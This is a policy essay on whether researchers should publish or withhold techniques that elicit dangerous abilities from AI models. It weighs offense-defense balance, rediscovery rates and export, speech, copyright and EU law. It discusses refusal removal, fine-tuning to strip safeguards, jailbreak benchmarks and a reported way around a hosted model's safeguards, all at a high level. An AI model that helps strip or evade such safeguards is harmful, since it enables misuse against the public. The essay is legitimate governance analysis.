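Attackers and evaluators can learn from the same paper, so keeping a technique secret reduces harm only if attackers lose more from the secrecy than defenders do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that decide which side loses more. The paper followed the dispute over GPT-2, in which people on both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. OpenAI compared its staged release to the "responsible disclosure" of software flaws, but one of the researchers who copied GPT-2 objected that security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that lessons about software apply directly to AI.

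### Five tests

For elicitation techniques, their framework comes down to five tests:

- how soon attackers would get the technique without the publication
- how much it adds to what attackers can already do
- how much it adds to what defenders can do
- whether anyone can repair the weakness and get the repair to everyone exposed
- whether misuse also takes scarce materials or skill

Publication matters most to people who are skilled enough to use a technique but not to discover it, a group Shevlane and Dafoe describe as being in a "Goldilocks zone". A well-funded state laboratory may discover the technique on its own, and someone who can't run a model gains nothing from reading about it. The form of publication changes who is in this zone, because an idea mostly helps groups that can already implement it, whereas working code helps people who could not have written it. Researchers can therefore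 publish a finding but withhold the tool that would make it easy to use.

Warnings help defenders most when they reveal an overlooked weakness, and do little when the danger is obvious. Publication also doesn't guarantee defenders anything they can use. Happe and Cito report that only 4 of the 27 papers on hacking agents that released code or prompts included a specific countermeasure.

Researchers often defend a risky publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, ten groups could each publish because they expect another group to, even if all ten would prefer that nobody did. But Shevlane and Dafoe take into account the chance that attackers will discover the technique themselves.

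These tests cover only security. A technique that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing if it brings large benefits to science or the economy.

### Why software is a special case

Publishing a software flaw often improves security because software is unusually easy to repair. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. New flaws are also fairly easy to find, so an attacker might well have found the same one anyway.

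Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing the locks by hand in each building. Knowledge of uranium enrichment in the 1960s favoured attackers even more, because a centrifuge blueprint would have helped a country build a bomb without helping its neighbours build better shelters.

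Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to fix than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the phone. People have good reasons to recognise one another by voice, and no software patch can change that. Detecting fakes solves only part of the problem. Researchers built Grover to generate fake news for study, and found that once they discarded the articles their detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

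The argument applies better to fake text and voices than to elicitation, where the main problem is that nobody can repair models that people have already downloaded. Defenders may still be able to patch the software that attackers target, but they may have many more patches to write.

### A model of who loses time

Withholding delays some people more than others. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this for a laboratory with a powerful AI model useful for both attack and defence. The laboratory can keep the model on its own servers, give it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions.

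The decision whether to withhold a technique affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal the weights or switch to a comparable foreign model. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is freely available. Defenders include software maintainers and small organisations, which often have few other ways to get a comparable model.

Commey assumes that, if the laboratory withholds the model, adversaries and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time, at a constant rate of λ per year, so their average wait is 1/λ years. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, their rates add up. For example, a group that would get one by theft at a rate of 0.2 a year and from a foreign release at 0.5 a year has a total rate of 0.7, so it waits about 17 months on average. Commey also assumes that a group has either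 an adequate substitute or nothing, and that the laboratory sticks to its announced policy.

After t years, the chance that a group still has no substitute is e^(−λt). Releasing the model gives it the capability for certain, so the expected gain from release is

ΔC = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the capability is to that group. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both (q = 1), then one year on, release has added 0.39 to the adversaries' expected capability and 0.50 to the defenders'. Defenders gain more because they were less likely to have found a substitute. Opportunistic attackers, whose rate is close to zero, gain almost the full 1.

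To count the whole period of access, and not just one date, Commey gives less weight to later years through a discount rate ρ. A group's total access under restriction is

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

With ρ = 0.35, this comes to 2.09 discounted years for the adversaries and 1.90 for the defenders. Restriction gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, release adds 0.82 to the adversaries' capability after a year and 0.22 to the defenders'.

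An access advantage for adversaries does not by itself justify release, because release also helps opportunistic attackers and nobody can undo it. In a simplified version of the model, Commey derives the adversary rate above which release becomes the better policy:

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

Here θ is the overall advantage of restriction if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the harm they would do if they had the model from the start. When θ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.35, λ* is also 0.35, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute within about 2.9 years on average. When θ is 0.8, release is better only if they would find one within about 9 months on average. If θ is 1 or more, perhaps because opportunistic misuse would be severe, restriction is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

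Giving defenders the model first helps only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders do this at rate μ and the head start lasts τ years, the probability of success is

P = [μ / (μ + λ)] × [1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)]

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's illustrative values of μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (μ = 0.5) and fast adversaries (λ = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would do hardly any better.

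Commey's model can't be used to determine which policy is best in practice, because nobody has measured most of its inputs. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and each policy was best in some of them. Keeping the AI model on the laboratory's servers was best in 18% of the combinations, but that share ranged from 8% to 32% when Commey narrowed or widened the range of assumptions. Commey's model is more useful as a guide to what a reviewer should try to measure.

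### From weights to techniques

Commey's approach of estimating the delay separately for each group also works for techniques, as does the rule that rates add up. The main difference is that substituting for a model requires training another model, whereas a substitute for a technique may be a one-page idea. If another group publishes that idea, attackers and defenders get it at the same time.

Publication by other researchers, which reaches adversaries and defenders alike, can outweigh all the other routes to a technique. In Commey's example, adversaries wait about 13 months on average and defenders about 17. If other researchers would also publish the technique at a rate of 4 a year, the total rates become 4.95 a year for adversaries and 4.70 for defenders. Both groups then wait about 11 weeks, with a difference of only four days. Withholding a technique that many others are about to publish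 therefore does little good, but it also does defenders little harm.

Withholding a technique can also hurt defenders more than withholding a model's weights. A laboratory that keeps the weights private can still let customers use the model, but when it keeps a technique private, outsiders usually can't benefit from it unless a custodian applies it for them.

The value of q also changes over time. Commey treats a model's usefulness as fixed, but a technique becomes more useful to attackers as open-weight models improve, as happened with the 2024 finding about refusals. The right decision about whether to withhold or publish a technique may therefore change from one year to the next.

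### How long a secret lasts

Suppose a team keeps a technique secret, and n other groups could find it. Each works independently and at a constant rate, and would take five years on average. Their rates add, so the average wait until one of them finds the technique is 5/n years. That is 30 months with 2 groups and 3 months with 20.

These averages make secrecy look slightly safer than it is, because the first rediscovery comes earlier than the average 63% of the time. The chance that the technique stays secret for six months is 14% with 20 groups and 82% with 2.

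A technique stays secret after a rediscovery if the finder also keeps quiet. If 16 of the 20 groups would withhold it securely, only the other 4 could make it public, and the average time before it gets out rises from 3 months to 15. This is a practical reason to ask what the whole field should do, as Shevlane and Dafoe recommend. One team's restraint achieves little in a crowded field, but a norm that most groups follow could achieve much more.

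Real groups are not independent, because they read the same papers and study the same models. If they tend to succeed at the same time, the first discovery comes later than the estimate of 5/n, but several others may follow almost immediately. The rate of discovery also probably rises each year rather than staying constant, because related research accumulates and makes a technique easier to find.

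AI-assisted research shortens the wait in two ways. It raises n, because people who could not have tackled a problem themselves can set AI agents to work on it, and it raises each group's rate, because experts can test more ideas. If AI increased the number of groups from 2 to 20 and halved each group's average time to two and a half years, secrecy would last about six weeks instead of 30 months.

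The best evidence that this is happening comes from software flaws. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that 12.7% of the flaws in their dataset had been discovered independently more than once. Bagnall (2026) estimated in *Re*, a May 2026 message to a security mailing list, that maybe a third of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba are now reported more than once. Willy Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), says the security list for Linux, a widely used operating system, used to get two or three reports a week and now gets five to ten a day, with daily duplicates, which "never happened before".

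The Linux kernel documentation's *security bugs* now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI assistance as public. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* says that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, blames duplicate bug reports on different people using the same tools. These accounts measure different things, so they don't give a reliable growth rate, but rediscovery seems much more common than it was.

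Other models do not always rediscover a flaw that one AI model has found. *HoF-Bench* (2026) reports that models below the frontier could rediscover most of a set of AI-discovered flaws, but only over repeated runs. Using several models helped because they missed different flaws. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026), GPT-5.5 found two of six target flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Both tests gave the models the files that contained the flaws, so a real search would have been harder. However, newer models would probably do better.

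Automated search may work even better for elicitation techniques than for software flaws. An AI agent can try a new prompt or fine-tuning method, run a test and see at once whether the score rises. Expensive training runs would slow this search, so cheap prompting methods are likely to stay secret for the least time.

Repairs have not sped up to match. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, examines 1,417 advisories from a programme that gives software companies 120 days to fix a flaw. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. Most of these fixes would come too late if the flaw stayed secret for only three months. Chrome's developers are faster, with median times of 16 to 26 days for flaws that AI systems found. A short period of secrecy can therefore be enough for a well-staffed team.

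### Pathogens and elicitation compared

The five tests give different results for pathogen research and for techniques that work on open-weight models.

| Test | Pathogen research | Elicitation technique for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| How soon others would find it | Often slowly, because few laboratories can do the experiments | Often quickly, because many groups can search cheaply |
| What it adds for attackers | Possibly a way to make a more dangerous microbe | More ability from models they already have, increasing as models improve |
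| What it adds for defenders | Help with vaccines, drugs and disease monitoring, which may take years | More realistic tests and larger safety buffers for future models |
| Whether anyone can repair the weakness | Sometimes, with a vaccine or treatment | Not in downloaded copies, but sometimes in whatever attackers target |
| Whether misuse needs scarce materials or skill | Yes: a laboratory, practical skill, and the microbe or its DNA | Little for small models, rented hardware for the largest, and laboratory work for biological weapons |

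Secrecy is likely to last longer in biology than in AI, though not always, since two teams produced the altered H5N1 viruses at about the same time. A leak also does less damage in biology, because physical obstacles make misuse harder.

The same obstacles apply to a technique that makes an AI model more helpful with biological weapons. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* estimates that open-weight models able to give amateurs significant help with such weapons would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, mostly through a small added chance of a pandemic. This rough guess depends heavily on how many competent bioterrorists there are. The essay also argues that much better screening of DNA orders and customers could remove most of the risk at this level of capability. Better screening would still work after the technique became public, so it is a more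 dependable safeguard than secrecy.

The essay nevertheless concludes that releasing such models probably does more good than harm, because access to the weights helps outside researchers reduce the risk of AI escaping human control. This argument is weaker for a technique that makes existing open models equally dangerous, because researchers already have those weights and publishing the technique would help them less. The essay's conclusion also changes for stronger models, such as those that could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half.

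### The case for withholding

Nobody can take back the weights of open models, so the spread of an unpublished technique is one of the few things people can still slow. Kembery argues that even a delay of a few hours or days can matter if defenders use the time to deploy patches. Slowing the spread slightly can also have a large cumulative effect. If one person starts by telling five others, and everyone who learns the technique tells five new people, 625 people hear it in the fourth round, compared with one if each person tells only one other.

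Downloaded models can't be patched, so withholding a technique helps only if defenders have something else specific to do with the time. They could fix software that attackers would target, tighten DNA screening, or delay the release of a model that the technique would make dangerous. Commey sensibly recommends tying defenders' head start to milestones, such as tested patches, so that the organisers can see whether it is producing any protection.

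Coordination can help even when the discoverers of an elicitation technique expect someone else to find it within months. Bagnall points out that AI makes it easier to work out an attack from a published patch, so it matters more that everyone patches at the same time. The discoverers of an elicitation technique could likewise agree on a publication date with the developers and software companies most affected.

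### The case against withholding

Easy rediscovery is the best reason to publish general techniques. If 20 groups could find a prompting method, hiding it inconveniences honest researchers for a few months until others find it anyway. This argument is much weaker for a hazardous training dataset that took experts months to write, because few groups would reproduce it by chance. It is also weaker for amateur attackers, who probably won't discover even a fairly simple technique themselves, so withholding a ready-made tool can still delay them after experts have rediscovered the idea.

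Foreign publication is harder to address. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Techniques are even easier to publish than weights. Researchers in other countries may agree to withhold some findings, since open-weight models can endanger their own countries too, but a norm that leaves out several capable groups won't last long. Countries should therefore focus on the few findings they would all fear to see published.

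Secrecy also leaves evaluators testing models with outdated methods. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure, which would partly solve this problem. At one level, researchers share weights, prompts or test records with vetted people who can repeat the work. At another, they publicly register that they are withholding something and why, then release it when the risk falls. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests ways around models' safeguards, recommends publishing overall results, broad types of attack and sanitised examples. These measures would warn most evaluators that their tests are out of date. They would help a small developer less if it learns that a better method exists but can't access it.

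Restriction also gives power to the companies that already have the best models and methods. Commey observes that a laboratory can profit from restricting access whether or not the restriction improves security, so it may restrict more than society would want. It can also release too much, for instance when publishing weights hurts a competitor and the harm from misuse falls on other people. An independent custodian would have less reason to restrict too much or too little, particularly if it had to review each restriction by a fixed date.

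Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* shares the concern about dependence on a few companies and argues against campaigning for restrictions on open weights in advance. The best closed models are ahead of open ones, so they give some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. Governments also tend to act quickly after a first serious incident, and most past bioterrorists have been incompetent. The essay concedes that AI could advance from slightly helpful to extremely dangerous before anyone carries out a small attack that alerts governments.

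Waiting for an incident before restricting release seems reasonable for most techniques, because broad restrictions would be costly and unpopular. It is riskier for a technique that would make many existing models much more dangerous at once, because a government could restrict new models after an incident but could not remove the technique or the existing models' weights from people's computers.

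### Caution about releasing models

Kembery considers the difficulty of containing powerful techniques a significant reason for caution about releasing models, especially open-weight ones. Developers can't be sure they have found every technique that would unlock a model's abilities. Inside a company, staff come and go, disagree about what is sensitive and may want credit for their discoveries. Public platforms are even harder to control. In about two minutes, Kembery found a Hugging Face post explaining how to bypass a tool that protects artists' work from AI imitation.

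This reasoning seems right for models whose weights are still private. One developer can decide not to publish a model's weights, but keeping a technique secret may require every group that finds it to cooperate. A promise to keep a technique secret is therefore not a good reason for developers to shrink a safety buffer.

Caution about future releases does not affect model weights people already have, so the decision to publish a technique still matters. Kembery's rule of thumb is to move quickly when a decision is reversible and slowly when it could cause irreversible harm. For a new technique, this favours a short delay while the team checks what it does to current models and warns the people who can act.

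Kembery also suggests that the safest course is sometimes not to fund the research. Withholding funding could make sense for a project whose main result would be a way to evade oversight, but it would be a mistake for elicitation research in general, because safety testing depends on that research.

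## What the law can reach

Voluntary restraint binds only the people who agree to it. A law could also bind a research group that insists on publishing a dangerous technique, or a website that distributes it. But most of the laws that might apply were written for other problems, such as weapons exports, DVD copying and spyware. A law might cover a published technique, a tool that carries it out, a modified model, or a service that runs a model for customers, but few laws cover all four.

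| Law | Published technique | Tool | Modified model | Service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | No | Not if it is public, with narrow exceptions | Not if its weights are public | Claimed in June 2026, then withdrawn |
| US ban on tools that defeat copy protection | Rarely | Yes | No | Yes |
| International controls on intrusion software | No | Yes, unless it is public | No | No |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI models | No | No | Only after very heavy retraining | Through duties on the model's provider |
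| EU ban on nudification apps | No | Yes, if it serves that purpose | Probably, if someone supplies it for that purpose | Yes |
| Chinese rules on generative AI | No | No | If someone offers it to the public as a service | Yes |

The laws on copy protection and intrusion software, though not written for AI safeguards, are useful precedents because both governed tools that researchers also needed.

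### What American export controls leave out

Export controls restrict what people may send abroad, including software and technical knowledge. Cremean (2026) describes the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as central to American efforts to balance innovation, technological advantage and security. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules for items that have both civilian and military uses.

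Those rules mostly exempt public information. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* exempts unclassified technology or software once somebody has made it available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exemption also covers a manuscript, dataset or algorithm that a researcher has submitted to a journal in the hope of publication. Another section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) exempts the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. These rules therefore don't cover a researcher who posts an elicitation technique online, even if the technique is dangerous.

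There are two exceptions. Some published encryption software is still controlled, and so are files posted online ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun, or its frame or receiver. The gun exception is more interesting for AI because it covers a file that makes a machine produce the gun, but not an article explaining how such guns work. BIS could in principle draw the same line between a ready-to-run tool for stripping safeguards and the research paper behind it. But it would have to write a new exception, and foreign programmers could still build their own tools from the paper.

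As with the H5N1 papers, the exemption for public information means that a team can post a technique for everyone without a licence but may need one to share it in confidence with vetted foreign researchers. This would rarely matter for a general fine-tuning method, which is unlikely to be a controlled technology, but it can matter a lot in biology.

*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes how export controls hamper safety testing. Under the "deemed export" rule, disclosing controlled information to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the best testers are Canadian, British or European. Their prompts, the model's answers and the final report may all contain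 controlled information. A licence can take a month or more, but companies feel pressed to finish testing within weeks. A company may therefore have to delay its release, keep foreign experts out of the tests, or risk breaking the law.

The Commerce Department's rules allow companies to share certain biological technology without a licence with people from the 43 countries of the Australia Group, which cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's separate rules on military technology have no such exception for biological agents. American testers may also worry about a ban on knowingly helping to design biological weapons, since persuading a model to describe one could look like help. Bloomfield and colleagues think good-faith testing should not count, but they want the Bureau of Industry and Security to say so in writing. They also propose a narrow exemption for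 approved organisations that screen their staff and keep records for the government.

This change seems sensible, and it should cover custodians of dangerous elicitation techniques as well as testers. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the present rules do have one advantage. A developer may be responsible if its public model gives controlled information to foreign users, so it has a good reason to test the model properly.

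### The rule that exempted open weights

In January 2025, a few days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended export controls to model weights for the first time. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above that threshold, and judged that the benefits to small companies, independent safety researchers and others outweighed the risks "for now". The framework also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since anyone could use the open model instead of stealing the closed one.

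BIS did consider modified models. Anyone could train published weights further and keep the exemption if the extra training stayed below 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. This limit was meant to leave ordinary fine-tuning alone, but it was very generous. Fine-tuning with 10²³ operations can be enough for a compute-equivalent gain of about 5, and it uses at most one two-hundredth of the limit.

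The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. A year later, Congress's auditor, the GAO, concluded that this announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned clients that the 2025 rule was still legally in force. The investment writer Gayed (2026) reports in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* that Commerce has now formally repealed the 2025 rule. The repeal appears to be part of a wider rule on chips that BIS issued in November 2026.

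### The order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

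A technique prompted the directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By the company's account, the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and the flaws it found were minor, already known and within reach of other public models. Anthropic had an incentive to play the matter down, and the government's letter gave no details, so outsiders could not judge who was right. Still, the episode illustrates how officials who have no power over a dangerous technique, even one that fits in a sentence or two, act against the model instead.

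The legal basis was thin for an order covering every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia will obtain an item.

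The order also treated the use of a hosted model as an export. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of software was not an export as long as the customer received no source code or underlying technology. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that authority. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

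Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on June 26, then lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 less than three weeks after imposing them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes a post on X in which Lutnick cited BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models now presented. Lifting the controls restored access but did not settle whether using a hosted model is an export.

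Foreign customers had meanwhile seen how quickly they could lose an American model. The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and promoted it as something any business could download and run on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, see this as a response to the order, though the order can have changed at most the timing or the marketing, since Z.ai can't have built a model overnight. But they are right that the order gave foreign companies a reason to prefer open weights, which is a problem for a policy meant to keep dangerous abilities under control.

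### Where export controls could work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. A published technique is even harder to control than published weights, because people can memorize it. For open models, the remaining chokepoints are probably the hardware and the companies that rent it out.

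Requiring export licences for open models themselves would be a blunt alternative. Developers would have to check who was downloading a model. According to Just Security, this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also opposes export controls that miss their aims, and recommends that policymakers pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models.

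The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has recently moved towards regulating access to hardware. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to customers headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains that the rule is meant to stop customers from getting around chip controls by renting the chips abroad. The rule depends on where the customer is based and how much computing it buys, so it does not cover a criminal in Europe who rents a few machines to run a stripped model. But it gives officials a working example of a control that applies to a service across borders.

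### Publication as protected speech

Congress could pass a law that explicitly covered techniques, but the law would have to comply with the First Amendment. The amendment protects speech from government restriction, especially from "prior restraint", meaning a ban or licence requirement that applies before publication. Three old disputes, two about encryption and one about the hydrogen bomb, are the closest guides.

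In the 1990s, the US government controlled strong encryption much as it controlled weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method together with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. Officials told him to get a licence. In 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one against the government in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. The panel treated source code as speech because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to each other. It found the licensing system unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applicants could wait indefinitely, and the courts could not review a refusal.

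The famous *Bernstein* decision binds no court, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. The panel had also stressed that its decision was narrow and did not treat all software as speech.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) carries more legal weight. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department would let him export a printed book containing the code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That holding binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. The judges added that code also makes computers do things, so the government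 can regulate it more easily than an essay. They sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the licence requirement was lawful.

The US government once blocked the publication of dangerous technical information for about six months. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which Howard Morland had pieced together from unclassified sources and interviews. In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal trial judge in Wisconsin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until a court can decide the whole case. The judge relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons no matter who produces it, and found that publication was likely to cause grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

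Then a Madison newspaper printed a letter from another amateur researcher with much of the same information. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, and the magazine published the article that November. A trial judge's temporary order does not bind other courts, so the case shows only that a judge may stop publication in extreme circumstances. It is also an early example of secrecy failing because someone else rediscovered the information, in a field with far fewer researchers than AI has now.

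A ban on publishing an elicitation technique would be harder to defend than the ban on Morland's article. Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI, and the harm from most techniques is neither immediate nor certain. The 2024 finding about refusals would clearly have failed the test, since the open models of the time could do little damage. The government would have a stronger case against a short method that let existing models guide an amateur through making a pathogen, but it would have to learn of the method before publication, and most authors post their papers without telling anyone first.

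The law is less clear on tools and weights. Under the reasoning in *Junger*, the government could restrict a safeguard-stripping program because of what it does, if the government had a substantial reason and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. Weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody can read billions of numbers and learn an idea from them. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. To avoid the faults that the *Bernstein* panel found, a licensing office should have published criteria, a deadline and a duty to defend its refusals in court, none of which the June order against Anthropic had.

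Criminal law instead looks at intent. It is a federal crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction while intending that they use it for a violent crime, or knowing that they plan to. This could apply to a person who gives a would-be terrorist a stripped model along with instructions, but it would not apply to a researcher who publishes for scientific reasons, even if a terrorist later reads the paper.

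The government has much more freedom to limit what researchers communicate when it funds their work. Researchers who accept federal money under the July 2026 life-sciences policy agree in advance to its limits on communication. An agency that funds AI research could attach similar conditions to projects likely to produce hazardous elicitation methods, but these would not affect companies and hobbyists who take no federal money.

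### The ban on tools that defeat copy protection

American copyright law has banned a whole class of software tools since 1998. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits people from making, importing, offering or otherwise trafficking in technology that gets around the digital locks on copyrighted works. A product or service is illegal if it meets any one of three conditions:

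- its makers designed it primarily to defeat the lock
- it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from defeating the lock
- the seller markets it for defeating the lock

The leading case is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The hacker magazine *2600* had posted DeCSS, a short program that decrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting or knowingly linking to it, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed.

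A law on AI safeguards could borrow this structure. A program that only removes refusals would meet the first condition, but general fine-tuning software would meet none. Section 1201 itself almost certainly wouldn't apply, because it protects copyrighted works, and a model's refusals are meant to protect the public.

Legislators would have to expect two problems. DeCSS stayed easy to find after the ruling, and people printed its code on T-shirts. The law also frightened legitimate researchers. In 2001, the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and several colleagues withdrew a paper on weaknesses in music watermarks after the recording industry warned they might face legal action. They presented it a few months later, but only after going to court. Section 1201 already had exemptions for encryption research and security testing, but these evidently weren't clear enough to reassure the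 researchers.

A similar ban for AI would need a stronger exemption, because evaluators routinely strip safeguards for worst-case testing. The ban could also be limited to distributing finished tools to the public, leaving evaluators free to build and share them privately. It would then mostly affect people who depend on someone else's tool, and the spread of stripped models suggests that most users do.

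### The intrusion software controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 countries to coordinate their export controls on weapons and dual-use technology. It has legal force in a country only once that country writes it into its own rules. In 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, its members added controls relating to "intrusion software", which avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how a program runs.

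The members left the intrusion software itself uncontrolled, so that people would not need a licence to send a virus sample to a colleague, and controlled the systems for creating, delivering and operating it. But they also controlled the "technology" for developing intrusion software, and that term was far too broad. It covered the knowledge someone shares when they find a flaw and explain to a foreign software company how to exploit it, so that the company can fix it.

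When BIS proposed to adopt the controls in May 2015, security companies and researchers sent more than 250 comments, nearly all critical. They pointed out that an international company might need a licence to discuss a flaw with its own staff abroad. BIS did not go ahead, and the United States asked the other members to renegotiate. In 2017, the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks, and narrowed the control on software to command-and-delivery systems. The American version took effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement, and allows most exports to most countries without a licence.

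Controls on spyware vendors' products were easier to defend throughout than controls on knowledge. Exploit descriptions and elicitation methods are useful to attackers and defenders for the same reason, so a control on the "technology" for unlocking AI models would probably repeat the mistake. Drafters could avoid it by covering finished products and writing exemptions for evaluation and disclosure before the rule comes out. Eight years is also much too long, because a technique discovered at the start of that process would have been common knowledge by the end.

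### Modified models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. All providers must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, though open-weight providers are exempt from much of this documentation unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the EU's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

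Someone who modifies another company's model can become a provider too. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set an indicative threshold for the compute used in the modification, which is a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier of a systemic-risk model can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations. A modifier who exceeds the threshold generally has to document only the changes, but one who does so with a systemic-risk model also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

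Almost no technique in this area comes close to the compute threshold. Suppose a model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold for a modifier is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning with 1% of the original compute uses 3 × 10²³ operations, about 1/33 of the threshold, and removing refusals would use even less. If the fine-tuning has a compute-equivalent gain of 5, the result performs like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, yet the person who produced it has no new duties under this test.

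Even the expensive techniques would fall well below the threshold of one third of the original training compute. Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers takes about 10%, and reasoning training probably takes less than 20%. Prompting and scaffolding involve no training. The threshold therefore applies to people who have more or less rebuilt a model, and has little to do with how much more dangerous a modification makes it.

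The Commission set the threshold so high because thousands of small firms fine-tune models for harmless purposes, and it used compute because they can measure it. Lowering the threshold to 1% would burden many of these firms and still miss refusal removal. A test based on results would work better. It could check whether a modification sharply reduces refusals or raises a systemic-risk model's score on a test of hazardous capabilities, although a small firm couldn't easily run such checks itself. Regulators could limit the requirement to modified models that are distributed publicly.

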